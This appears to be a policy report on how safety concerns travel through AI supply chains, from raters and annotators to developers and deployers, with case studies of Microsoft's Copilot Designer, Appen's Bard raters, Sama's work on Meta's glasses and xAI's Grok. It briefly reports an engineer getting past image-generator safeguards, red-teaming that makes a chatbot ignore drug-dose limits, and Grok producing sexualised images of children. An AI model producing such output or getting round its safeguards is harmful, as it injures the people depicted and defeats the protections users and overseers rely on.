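# Reporting channels for safety concerns across AI supply chains

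## The AI supply chain and the parts of a reporting channel

A reporting channel is a route by which someone who notices a danger can tell a person or body with the power to act on it. In artificial intelligence, these channels have to run between companies, because many companies work on the same model. One labels the data, another trains the model, and others test it, rent out access to it or build it into products. A safety concern is a reasoned belief, held by someone at any of these companies, that the model or the way a company builds or uses it may seriously harm people. It doesn't have to involve a broken law.

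Researchers call this network of companies the AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations. In the paper's terms, an organisation is "upstream" of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work, and the recipient is "downstream". The two positions that matter most here are the developer, which trains a model and can change it, and the deployer, a company or public body that uses another company's model in its own product or work. One firm can be both. OpenAI, for example, trains models and runs its own chatbot. The map has gaps because it relies on news articles, press releases and company blogs, and it covers large developers most thoroughly. It probably misses private contracts with labelling firms and outside testers.

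### From labelled data to a clinic's chatbot

A chain of clinics might put a chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions. The clinics did not train the model behind it, and neither did most of the people who shaped the chatbot's answers.

The work begins with people who write, sort and rate text. Developers buy much of this work from data vendors, companies that supply labelled data, ratings or human feedback. Cen and colleagues list Scale AI as a supplier of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Mercor, a younger vendor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The blog beSpacific quotes reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic have been Mercor's clients.

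Some of these workers are employed by suppliers, companies that sell work to the developer, and have no contract with the developer itself. Others are independent contractors, who are self-employed and paid directly for their work. AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, and about a fifth were independent contractors. There can be further layers between worker and developer. One vendor, GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Google's products, also drew workers from at least seven staffing subcontractors. Much of the work happens far from the developers' offices. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reported that Kenyan workers were still doing AI training and moderation.

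Raters can see problems that the developer might miss. One respondent to the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, who worked for a GlobalLogic subcontractor, had a task in which the model recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. The worker knew the advice was false. More than half of those with a target time per task felt that the targets were often too short for accurate work, and one rater described being told to ask Google's own model, Gemini, instead of doing independent research. A rater who had to rush knows something about the data that the developer can't see in the finished ratings, where a guess can look exactly like a careful judgement. Because the survey recruited through social media and worker networks, its percentages are a poor guide to how common these problems are, but the individual accounts show that raters do notice them.

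Training itself is mostly the job of the developer's own researchers and engineers. They have the fullest view of anyone in the chain, including internal test results and the arguments over whether a model is ready for release. Their managers may still not know what a technical team knows. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a government-led project to build highly capable AI, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025)

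 recommends formal reporting requirements from technical teams to project leadership, so that news of dangerous capabilities travels upwards.

Before release, outsiders may test the model. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests or audits a developer's models. Developers also use red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, and data vendors sell red-teaming too. A former worker on the platform Outlier described two-hour slots for "adversarial probing" to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, and said there was no pay if the model did not break in time. A tester of the clinics' chatbot might find that a dangerous answer about drug doses returns in slightly different wording after the developer believes it has fixed the fault. An evaluator's employee might see that the testing period was too short to support the conclusion the developer wants to publish.

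The clinics may then rent the model through a cloud company. For example, Cen and colleagues report that ByteDance accessed OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Staff at a cloud company might notice the same failure or kind of abuse at several customers, but they cannot retrain the model.

Finally, engineers at the clinics connect the chatbot to appointment records and watch real patients use it, so they can see failures that appear only in that setting. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that an update to the underlying model can introduce new errors into a product without the deployer's knowledge, and that the deployer may be unable to reverse the update. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes how a flaw in a widely used model can surface in many places at once. If fifty deployers each see the same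 strange answer, only someone who receives reports from all of them can recognise the pattern.

### Four kinds of message

If the rater who saw the ginkgo answer writes that the model gives false medical advice and that the time limits let such answers into the training data, that is a safety concern. A complaint from the same rater about unpaid hours spent waiting for tasks is a labour grievance, meaning a worker's complaint about their own pay, treatment or working conditions.

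A flaw report is more technical. A red-teamer sends someone who can fix the fault the exact wording that makes the chatbot ignore its limits on drug doses, with the steps to reproduce it. An incident report concerns harm that an AI system has caused or nearly caused. The clinics would file one if a patient put off treatment on the chatbot's advice. The law often requires companies to file such reports.

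A single event can raise more than one kind of concern. A five-minute limit on fact-checking is a bad working condition and also a reason to distrust the data. *Meta's AI Smart Glasses Lead to Worker Harm and Privacy Violations* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, covers both workers' exposure to graphic footage and the privacy of the people filmed.

The distinction matters because companies often have a channel for one kind of message and none for another. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies on flaw reports, found that 36% of vendors had no disclosure channel. Among companies that provide models, 48% ran a disclosure programme for AI flaws, compared with 17% of other AI vendors, perhaps because the others do not control the models in their products. Only 5% accepted reports on content safety, such as discrimination or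 misinformation, although these problems made up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents. Most disclosure channels would handle the rater's worry about rushed work badly, since it does not describe a fault that an engineer can reproduce. A grievance mechanism is a set procedure through which affected people can complain to or about a company and seek a remedy. It might recover the rater's wages, but its staff would seldom be able to judge a model.

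### What a channel consists of

Designing a reporting channel starts with deciding who may use it. Lawyers call the part of a whistleblower law that defines who is protected its personal scope. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 75% for its "speak-up culture", citing a promise that Microsoft employees can report concerns anonymously if they wish and will be protected from retaliation. The quoted promise does not mention suppliers' workers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats the coverage of contractors as a central question and describes a trade-off in which wider coverage may improve accountability, but developers may have to pay for more reporting channels and legal frameworks.

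Material scope is what a person may report with protection. A channel limited to reports of lawbreaking would exclude many safety concerns, including the rater's.

A reporting channel also needs someone to receive the report. An internal channel is run by or for the company concerned, while an external channel leads to a regulator, prosecutor, legislature or other outside body. To check the report, the recipient usually needs access to the model or its training records and a way to question the reporter. An annotator, for example, may be able to offer only a memory of what was on the screen.

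Checking a report is of little use if the recipient cannot act on it. A manager at a labelling firm might confirm that raters are rushing but be unable to retrain the model or delay its release. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that a channel for dissent resolve concerns, not just collect them. The reporter also needs a reply, because without one they cannot tell whether the developer fixed the problem, rejected the report or never received it.

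The remaining part is protection from retaliation. Retaliation means any penalty for making a report, including dismissal, blacklisting, loss of tasks and the ending of a supplier's contract. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests having a surrogate speak for the dissenter to preserve anonymity. That would help less where only a handful of people worked on the task, since the content of the report may reveal who made it.

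When a developer's own employee raises a concern, the same company can usually both fix the model and punish the employee. Elsewhere in the chain, the person who sees the problem, the company that can fix it and the employer that can punish the person may be three different parties. A labelling firm, for example, is not bound by the developer's promise not to retaliate, and it cannot change the model even if it takes the concern seriously. Hopkins and colleagues describe a "nobody's fault" environment in which upstream and downstream companies can each plausibly blame the other. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, find that subcontracted data workers often lack clear routes for complaints and that some companies exploit the doubt over who is responsible. They were writing about working conditions, but safety concerns have to pass between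 the same companies.

People who work at a distance from the developer may have one advantage, since the developer does not pay their salaries. But the developer can still decide whether their employer has any work. When Meta ended a major contract in April 2026, the outsourcing firm Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

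### Five people who might need one

This report uses five imaginary people as test cases for the channels and laws. The safety researcher, whom a developer's own channel fits best, is included for comparison.

| Person | Who pays them | What they might notice | Who can change the model | Who can penalise them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at the developer | The developer, as an employee | A failed safety test shortly before release | The developer | The developer |
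| Freelance red-teamer | The developer, as an independent contractor | A dangerous answer that survives a fix | The developer | The developer, by offering no more work |
| Evaluator's employee | The evaluator | A test too short to support the published conclusion | The developer | The evaluator, which may itself fear losing access to models |
| Annotator in Nairobi | An outsourcing firm | False medical answers that pass under time pressure | The developer | The outsourcing firm, whose contract the developer can end |
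| Engineer at a deployer | The deployer | New errors after a model update | The developer; the deployer can only restrict or withdraw its own product | The deployer |

A freelance red-teamer's arrangement involves only two parties, but retaliation would still be hard to prove because the company can cut off a freelancer's work without dismissing them. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, most of them without pay, and a former Outlier worker who lost access for three months came to suspect that an automated flag was the cause. To the worker, a suspension in retaliation for a safety report could look the same as an automated one.

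Fear of a penalty may be enough to stop an annotator from reporting a concern. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) surveyed 81 current and former data workers, most of them in Kenya. Of the 63 who answered a question about difficulties at work, 52 named fear of reprisal for speaking up. Nearly all the respondents were content moderators, who screen posts for social media platforms, so the figure is only a rough guide to how annotators feel.

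## What happened when people outside the developer raised concerns

Four public cases from 2023 to 2026 are documented well enough to trace a concern from the person who noticed the problem to the people who could have acted on it. The first began with an engineer at a deployer, the second with a rater at a data vendor, and the third with annotators at an outsourcing firm in Nairobi. The fourth began with data workers at xAI, most of whom worked for the developer itself, so it helps separate problems caused by distance from the developer from those that arise inside a single company.

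Public cases over-represent failures. If a team leader passes a rater's worry to the developer and someone there fixes the data, the rater has no reason to write to Congress and no journalist hears about it. The four cases are therefore good evidence of where a report can get stuck, but they can't show how often that happens.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones was a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft who worked on AI products for retail customers, according to ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. Microsoft's Copilot Designer, which makes pictures from written prompts, used DALL-E 3, a model OpenAI had trained. Microsoft was the deployer, so Jones was in roughly the same position as the clinics' engineer, though his employer was far larger.

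In December 2023 he discovered that he could get past some of the safeguards against harmful images, Capital Brief reports. He also found that harmful images could appear without any workaround. According to AIWI, an organisation that helps AI whistleblowers find support, text about abortion rights produced images of demons and monsters, and prompts about car accidents produced sexualised images of women. It was up to OpenAI to repair the weakness in DALL-E 3, but Microsoft had chosen to offer a product that could produce these images, and it could warn customers or withdraw the product without OpenAI's help.

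Jones told his managers first. They replied that Copilot Designer was derived from OpenAI's model and that he should take the concern to OpenAI. He did so through the proper channel and, by AIWI's account, received no response. He then published a letter to OpenAI's board of directors, but it did not stay public. Jones alleged that Microsoft's legal team had blocked his attempts to alert people to the problem, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*.

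*Microsoft Engineer Raises Alarm Over Its AI Tool* (Market Realist, 2024) mentions that he then wrote to US senators. On 6 March 2024 he sent a letter to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. He also wrote to Microsoft's board. By then he had spent three months on the matter, and his complaint had grown from a fault in a model into an objection to how Microsoft sold it. CNN reports that he criticised the company for marketing the tool as safe, including for children, despite risks that he said it knew about. He asked Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer from public use until it had better safeguards, and to add disclosures to it.

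Microsoft told reporters that it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" to Jones, according to Fortune (2024). This advice could have helped, since a formal channel may well reach different people than a line manager does. But Jones had already reported the issue inside the company and had been referred elsewhere. Someone at Microsoft still needed to get a reply from OpenAI, and neither the referral nor the later advice made anyone responsible for that.

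Jones still worked as an engineer at Microsoft when he wrote to the FTC, but by his account the company refused his main request and left the tool in public use. Microsoft was a close business partner of OpenAI and had more influence over it than almost any other customer. An engineer at a chain of clinics who followed the same referral would probably have less chance of getting an answer.

### Ed Stackhouse and the raters behind Bard

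Ed Stackhouse rated answers from Bard, as Google's chatbot was then called, for the Australian data vendor Appen. He told lawmakers in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (Stackhouse, 2023) that he had been a Google rater for ten years and earned $14.50 an hour. Raters often had too little time to evaluate longer answers, and he believed this could make Bard dangerous.

An example in the work instructions shows why a rushed rating might matter. According to Fortune (2023), it covered the evidence a rater could use to determine the right dose of lisinopril, a medicine for high blood pressure.

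The raters first spent nearly a year pressing their employer for better pay and conditions. In January 2023 they won their first pay rise, though it left them below $15 an hour. In May 2023 Stackhouse sent a letter to a Senate hearing on rules for AI. Two weeks later Appen dismissed six workers, including him.

The six filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that protects workers who organise. The Alphabet Workers Union, which co-wrote the survey of data workers described earlier, said the charges named Google and Appen as joint employers. Naming both mattered because Google set the work and Appen had fired the workers. The union later announced that Appen's human resources department had written to the workers, offering them their jobs back with back pay. By September 2023 Stackhouse was in Washington again, urging lawmakers to listen to Google's workers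 when writing rules for AI.

Of the people in these cases, the Appen raters who worked on Bard got the clearest remedy, which was for their dismissals. They had combined their safety concern with a labour grievance, which the law had a procedure for handling. Their complaint was about whether Appen had punished people for organising, and a labour board can decide that without assessing whether Bard's ratings were reliable.

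Google answered the safety concern, but only in public. It said that some raters who worried about accuracy might have been working on tone, presentation or other qualities instead. It added that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and were one of several ways in which it promoted accuracy. This is a fair answer to the fear that a single careless rating could make Bard give a wrong dose, but a weaker one to Stackhouse's complaint about a time limit that applied to many raters at once. If they all guess when rating the same kind of long medical answer, their errors may all be in the same direction, in which case averaging more ratings would not remove them. Google did not announce longer task times.

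It is unclear how far other raters could rely on the same remedy. According to Fortune (2025), the NLRB can order a company to change a policy or reinstate workers with back pay, but it cannot make companies pay punitive damages or hold executives personally liable. The NLRB had ruled that Alphabet, Google's parent, controlled two other groups of contract staff closely enough to count as their employer, but Alphabet refused to negotiate and contested the ruling in federal court. Appen's offer of reinstatement left open whether Alphabet also counted as the Bard raters' employer. Another charge against Google and Appen, filed on 29 January 2024, alleges that their rules coerced workers. The NLRB's case page, *Google LLC and Appen as joint employers* (2024), lists it as open.

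In early 2025 President Trump dismissed two of the board's top appointees. That February GlobalLogic, another of Google's vendors, fired Levario, a rater who was prominent in a union campaign there. Levario and others filed complaints, but according to The Nation (2025), the board's condition left them little legal recourse. Their dispute was about pay and organising, not a danger in a model, but it is relevant to Stackhouse's case because the board had been the only outside body where he and his colleagues could challenge their dismissals.

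### Sama's annotators and Meta's smart glasses

Meta sells Ray-Ban and Oakley camera glasses with a built-in assistant that can describe what the wearer is looking at. To improve the assistant, Meta sent some footage from the glasses to Sama, the outsourcing firm in Nairobi, where annotators labelled plants, vehicles and everyday objects.

Workers who saw footage from Meta's AI smart glasses described people using the toilet, undressing and having sex, as well as legible bank cards. One said a man put his glasses on a bedside table, and his wife then came in and undressed, apparently unaware of the camera. "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording," one worker said of the people in such clips, as quoted by Gioino (2026) in *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*.

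Hardly anyone except the annotators could have raised this safety concern. The wearer may have forgotten that the camera was on, and the person in the background may never learn that a recording exists. The annotator may be the first person to look at the clip and realise that somebody in it never agreed to be recorded. Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer interviewed by Gioino, thought bystanders were most at risk and said that US privacy laws were not designed to protect them.

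The annotators had no mechanism for flagging footage that they believed the glasses had captured without consent, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. They could not contact the people they saw, and they could not refuse the work without risking their jobs. ChannelNews' *Meta Employees Caught Viewing Intimate Footage Through Smart Glasses* reports that more than 30 Sama employees spoke to two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten. They did so despite strict confidentiality agreements, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* (2026). The newspapers published their investigation on 27 February 2026.

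Meta replied that it sometimes used contractors to review what people shared with its AI, that its privacy policy disclosed this, and that "this data is first filtered to protect people's privacy". According to *Eyes Wide Open?*, a note on the affair by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the filtering includes blurring faces, but workers disputed that it worked reliably. Meta had a better case on disclosure. Hall pointed out that its terms did mention manual review, and he was unsure whether the company was legally liable. But a clause in the terms does not help a bystander who has never read them, and only the annotators could see how often the blurring failed.

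On 4 March, within a week of the report's publication, two plaintiffs filed a class action in the United States. They accused Meta and Luxottica of America, the glasses' maker, of failing to disclose that footage went to a Kenyan subcontractor for labelling.

Meta then gave formal notice that it was ending what Sama called a "major engagement" in Nairobi, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Sama tried to persuade Meta to keep the work there but failed, according to Capital FM. On 16 April, Sama issued the 1,108 redundancy notices mentioned earlier, mostly to people who had worked on the contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) reports that the workers had six days' notice. These were comparatively good jobs. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked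 Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, cites a study by two economists that put pay at Sama's delivery centre at about $301 a month with benefits, roughly two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage.

On 9 November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama had written to its creditors to say it was winding down and selling its assets. Sama blamed lawsuits. Former content moderators had been suing it over working conditions for years before anyone wrote about the glasses, so the liquidation can't be attributed to the annotators' disclosures alone. Any annotator with a claim against Sama now has to pursue it against a company that is closing.

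It is harder to say whether the glasses became any safer for bystanders. Ending the contract meant these workers no longer handled the footage, but that alone does not stop the glasses from recording or remove Meta's need for people to label the recordings. The disclosures came during a divided European debate. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain asked for a common EU position on smart glasses, partly out of concern for bystanders. At the same time, EU member states were backing changes to data protection law that could make it easier to train AI on such recordings, according to Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*. One proposal would remove people's unconditional right to object.

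### Two suppliers that lost their client

Appen had lost its largest contracts in much the same way. On 21 January 2024, Alphabet told Appen that it would terminate all their contracts, effective 19 March. According to Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024), Google's work brought in about a third of Appen's revenue, and the union expected the decision to affect at least 2,000 subcontracted workers in the United States and Canada. The jobs that Stackhouse and his colleagues had won back the year before depended on this work.

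In both cases, workers spoke in public and their employer later lost the client, after about eight months at Appen and just under seven weeks at Sama. Neither sequence proves that the client was punishing anyone. Alphabet dropped every Appen contract, not just the one for rating Bard, and companies move this kind of work between vendors because of price and quality. The timing at Sama is more suggestive of a link. WeeTracker reports that a workers' organisation saw a connection with the disclosures, while Meta gave a different reason for leaving and Sama disputed that reason. Outsiders can't check which account is right because the evidence lies in Meta's internal decisions and its dealings with Sama.

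A worker at another vendor might reasonably stay quiet even if both decisions were purely commercial, because they can see that people spoke up and a large number of colleagues then lost their jobs, including many who had said nothing. A rater fired by Appen can ask a labour board to reverse the dismissal. But if Google stops buying from Appen, there may be no job to return to, and Google never employed the rater.

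The supplier has its own reason to keep its workers quiet, because it could lose its client if they speak out. A dismissal letter from 2019 shows this more directly than the timing of any contract. That year Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung, a moderator of Facebook posts who had led an attempt to form a union. Sama wrote in the letter that his actions had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk, according to TIME reporting that Vota cites. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Motaung's complaint was about working conditions, but a supplier that fears losing a client over a union has at least as much to fear from an annotator who criticises the client's product.

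Public cases probably also leave out milder penalties. Outsourcing firms in Nairobi put workers "on the bench", keeping them on call without pay until there are tasks for them, and some never hear from the firm again. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) describes the practice and finds that workers have little chance to appeal against the automated scores that affect their shifts and contracts. Nobody in that account had reported a danger in a model, but a firm could use benching, like the suspensions described earlier, to disguise a penalty for doing so.

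### xAI's data workers

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, has its own "human data" team to review and label material. In September 2025, Business Insider published accounts from some of these workers. It had interviewed more than 30 current and former employees, and twelve described encountering sexually explicit material, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged* (2025). Some had encountered AI-generated images or text depicting the sexual abuse of children.

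xAI had built sexual features into Grok, including a flirtatious avatar that undressed on command and a "spicy" setting for making images and videos. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, told Business Insider that a company which draws no hard line at unpleasant content has more grey areas to police. That makes a data worker's report harder to write. Workers at xAI could not treat every explicit request as a sign that something had gone wrong, as they could at a company that bans all sexual content. They had to explain why one explicit request was unlawful when the next was an ordinary use of the product.

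In spring 2025 the company had also asked the team to accept such material in advance, giving them a waiver which stated that the job would expose them to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content", according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin). A waiver of this kind deals with the worker's own distress but gives no guidance on what to do about a model that produces abuse material. Someone who has signed it may also worry that any objection will sound like a refusal to do the job.

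Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI ignored internal warnings as it embraced sexualised material. Insiders told IBTimes UK that resistance within the company had held back stricter controls (*Elon Musk's xAI in Crisis as More People Speak Out*). It's unclear from the public record whether any of the warnings came from the data workers, or whether these workers had a channel to the people who decided what Grok would generate.

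US technology companies report child sexual abuse material to an outside body, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. The centre said that xAI had filed no reports of AI-generated material in 2024, according to the Particle.news summary *xAI Workers Describe Exposure to Explicit Material and AI-Generated CSAM*. That figure covers the year before the workers' accounts appeared, so it doesn't show that xAI failed to report anything they flagged in 2025.

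The problem became public about three months after those accounts. In the first days of January 2026, Grok was producing sexualised images of children for users of the social network X. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's Grok under fire for generating explicit AI images of minors* (2026), a post from Grok's account admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes, but a post by a chatbot's account is weak evidence of what its developer had decided. X's safety team said that it would remove illegal content, suspend accounts and work with the police. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that users who made such content would face consequences. Both replies concentrated on the users rather than the product, which was the subject of the workers' accounts.

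Within days of the public outcry, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, made what it called "urgent contact" with X and asked X and xAI how they were complying with British law, Fortune (2026) reported. xAI put the image feature behind a paywall rather than removing it, according to Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that later rated Grok unsafe for teenagers. The data workers' accounts and the scandal both pointed to the same weakness in a product built to be explicit. This does not show that heeding the workers would have prevented the January images, since their accounts concerned material they met in training work and the scandal concerned a feature on X.

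Unlike Jones and the annotators at Sama, the people who warned xAI worked inside the company that controlled the model, but the company could still overrule them.

None of these public cases involves evaluators' staff. Their concerns may reach developers during routine testing, or evaluators may keep disagreements private because they depend on developers for access.

| Who raised the concern | Route | Where it stopped |
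|---|---|---|
| Jones | Microsoft's managers | They sent him to OpenAI |
| Jones | OpenAI's reporting channel | He received no response |
| Jones | Open letter to OpenAI's board | Microsoft's lawyers blocked his public warning, by his account |
| Jones | Senators, the FTC and Microsoft's board | No known order to change the product |
| Stackhouse and other raters | Appen | Pay rose, but the time pressure continued |
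| Stackhouse | Letter to a Senate hearing | Appen dismissed him and five others |
| The six dismissed raters | Labour board | Appen reinstated them; the quality of Bard's ratings was outside the case |
| Sama's annotators | Swedish newspapers | A lawsuit followed, but Meta ended the contract and Sama cut 1,108 jobs |
| Insiders at xAI | Warnings within the company | xAI ignored them, according to Siddiqui and colleagues |
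| xAI's data workers | Business Insider | Regulators stepped in only after the images of January 2026 |

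## Confidentiality clauses, hidden clients and insecure contracts

Jones, Stackhouse and the annotators at Sama all knew whose product worried them. Many data workers don't, and someone who can't name the model or the company behind it has nowhere to send a concern. Others know where to report a concern but believe their contract forbids it, or expect to lose their income if they do.

### Working for an unnamed client

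Participants at an African consultation for *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report by the German government's development agency, GIZ, said that firms assign annotators tasks such as drawing boxes around objects in photographs without explaining what the data is for, how the client will use it or what the risks are. GIZ's three 2026 reports on data work, written by the Aapti Institute, draw on interviews with experts and consultations in three regions, so they show which problems recur but not how many workers have them.

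Whether an instruction is dangerous often depends on what the task is for. Suppose the guidelines tell annotators to skip people who are partly hidden behind a vehicle. In a system that counts shoppers in a car park, this would cause a small error, but in a self-driving car it could kill someone. Privacy International's *Data labellers build AI in secret* gives a similar example of a car that has to recognise a person walking a bicycle across the road. The article describes labellers at companies such as Remotasks who often don't understand their tasks or know what they are for.

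Remotasks belongs to Scale AI, whose customers include OpenAI and the US military. Scale AI discloses the link in *Scale and Remotasks* (2023), which describes Remotasks as a platform that supports the company's annotation business. But workers can't tell from the platform's name who owns it, and those who find out still have to guess which of Scale AI's customers ordered the task.

Outsiders have trouble tracing the clients too. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's study for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, used public sources to identify at least 30 companies that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon, Google and Meta had refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. Many suppliers serve several of the five. According to Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be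 Held Accountable*, Appen works for all of them except Google, so an Appen worker has at least four possible clients.

The survey by Pidoux and colleagues was part of a longer effort to map this industry in Africa. For seven months, members of the African Content Moderators Union met weekly with researchers from PersonalData.IO, a data rights organisation. The union members' own knowledge was essential because data firms change their names and sometimes describe their work only as "call centre services". Using this knowledge and company websites, the group mapped 17 firms with operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, but it had information about clients for only seven of the firms. A new annotator at one of the other ten is unlikely to identify its clients alone, since former insiders and academics working together could not.

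### What workers have signed

Even workers who know the client are usually bound by a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Of the 63 people who told Pidoux and colleagues about difficulties at work, 42 named strict confidentiality agreements. Employers do not always give workers a copy, which makes it harder to find out what these agreements forbid.

*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) describes how five former content moderators used European law to request their personal data between November 2024 and March 2025. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, and it can apply to a company with European operations even when the worker lives elsewhere. Three moderators in Kenya sent requests to Teleperformance, an outsourcing company based in Paris, and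 two in Nigeria sent theirs to Sama, which has offices in the Netherlands. Both companies initially replied that Kenyan law applied, not the GDPR. The workers each sent up to three follow-ups. One encountered a broken link, and Teleperformance's online form was tied to an address that accepted no replies.

In the end, Teleperformance sent one worker a contract, another an appointment letter and the third neither. Sama sent both workers their contracts and NDAs, though one NDA initially lacked its second page. Five workers are too few to show what is typical, and these five had help from a data protection officer. Still, the documents are better evidence of what the companies demanded than a worker's memory of a form signed years earlier.

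Sama's NDA covered any information related to the company's operations, including details about its employees. Workers had to stay silent for five years after the contract ended, and Sama could ask a court to order them not to speak. Both of these terms were on the missing page.

A definition that broad could prevent even a report to the client. An annotator who told Meta that colleagues were guessing at labels would be revealing something about Sama's operations. The annotator promised confidentiality to Sama, even though Meta ordered the work and would have to deal with the bad data.

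It's unclear whether the NDA exempted reports to authorities. Tighanimine and colleagues concentrate on three of its 17 clauses and mention no exemption in them. In some countries, a statute would override an NDA's ban on such reports. But annotators can't check for an exemption if they don't have a copy of the NDA, and they are unlikely to know about the statute without a lawyer.

Workers may also avoid people who could explain their rights. In *Data Workers’ Inquiry*, an interview with the German news site Netzpolitik, researcher Milagros Miceli described workers who had not sought legal or psychological advice because someone told them doing so would break the NDA. According to GIZ's consultations, managers in Africa often read confidentiality clauses as banning even informal conversations about distress.

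Equidem, a labour rights organisation, saw this fear when it looked for workers to interview. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry’s Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025) reports that 75 of the 105 workers it approached in Colombia declined to speak, as did 68 of 110 in Kenya. Local organisers and union leaders blamed NDAs. People turn down interviews for many reasons, and talking to a campaign group is riskier than writing to a team leader. But a worker who is unsure what the NDA allows would also be unsure about writing to the developer.

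Those interviews led to Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). Equidem reports 113 interviews, but some sources give the study's size as 116 workers. Altiorem's summary, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, explains that 116 is the number of workers with whom Equidem "engaged". The research covered Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, and Equidem's own page adds Ghana. Of those interviewed, 42 worked for subcontractors of Meta, 24 for those of ByteDance and 17 for those of OpenAI. The workers described gag clauses, punishment for speaking out and severe psychological harm. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI replied that it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims. Most of the people approached in Colombia and Kenya refused, so the study probably missed many of the workers who were most afraid.

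Freelancers on online platforms accept terms of use instead of negotiating a contract. Fairwork's *Cloudwork Report 2025* (2025), which scored 16 platforms for many kinds of online work, found evidence that seven met all its criteria for clear and available terms. According to an Intercept Brasil investigation cited by Silva, one platform used by Google required workers to give up their right to collective legal action. Such a clause makes it more expensive for workers to fight any penalty that follows a safety report, though it doesn't forbid them from making one.

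Vendors also have a commercial reason to demand silence. Amazon's cloud business recommends data-labelling firms to its customers, and says in its promotional material that it checks whether the firms' employees sign NDAs. Silva found no indication that it also checks working conditions.

### Work that can end without a dismissal

An employer can get rid of a worker on a short contract by letting the contract expire. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 20 of the 63 people who answered a question about contract length had contracts of six months or less, and another seven had no contract. Almost all the contracts of under three months were at Sama. Of the 81 respondents, 67 were out of work, so the survey is weighted towards people who had left the industry, and they may have had worse contracts than those who stayed.

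The documents obtained under the GDPR show that Sama renewed one moderator's contract twice for a year, then for a week, and then for three months. One of the five workers said that with renewal so uncertain, raising concerns carried no weight and risked termination. A worker whose contract runs out, like a freelancer who gets no more tasks, has no dismissal to challenge and has to show that the company would otherwise have renewed the contract.

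Work on online platforms may have no end date. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026) describes workers who lost access to their accounts without a clear reason or any way to appeal. Algorithmic management, in which software assigns tasks and measures workers' performance, also removes the supervisor a worker might have told about a problem. In the study, one expert describes a worker who persuaded a supervisor to lighten a stressful workload, but workers who get their tasks from a software queue have nobody to persuade. The annotator in Nairobi is probably better off than a freelancer here, because outsourcing firms have team leaders, although GIZ also reports that concerns often get lost in the layers of management above them.

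The software leaves raters little time even to write a report. Another expert described a limit of 50 seconds per task, and some systems automatically flag inactivity. A rater who spends ten minutes explaining why an answer is dangerous uses up the time for twelve tasks, and the system may flag them as idle.

A company can also punish people more mildly through their pay. Bonuses can make up as much as 70% of a worker's income, according to Altiorem's summary of the Equidem study. The contracts obtained under the GDPR capped bonuses at 20% of gross monthly salary but did not specify the targets, and some workers said they met their targets and received no bonus. A company could withhold a bonus after a safety report without giving a reason that anyone could check.

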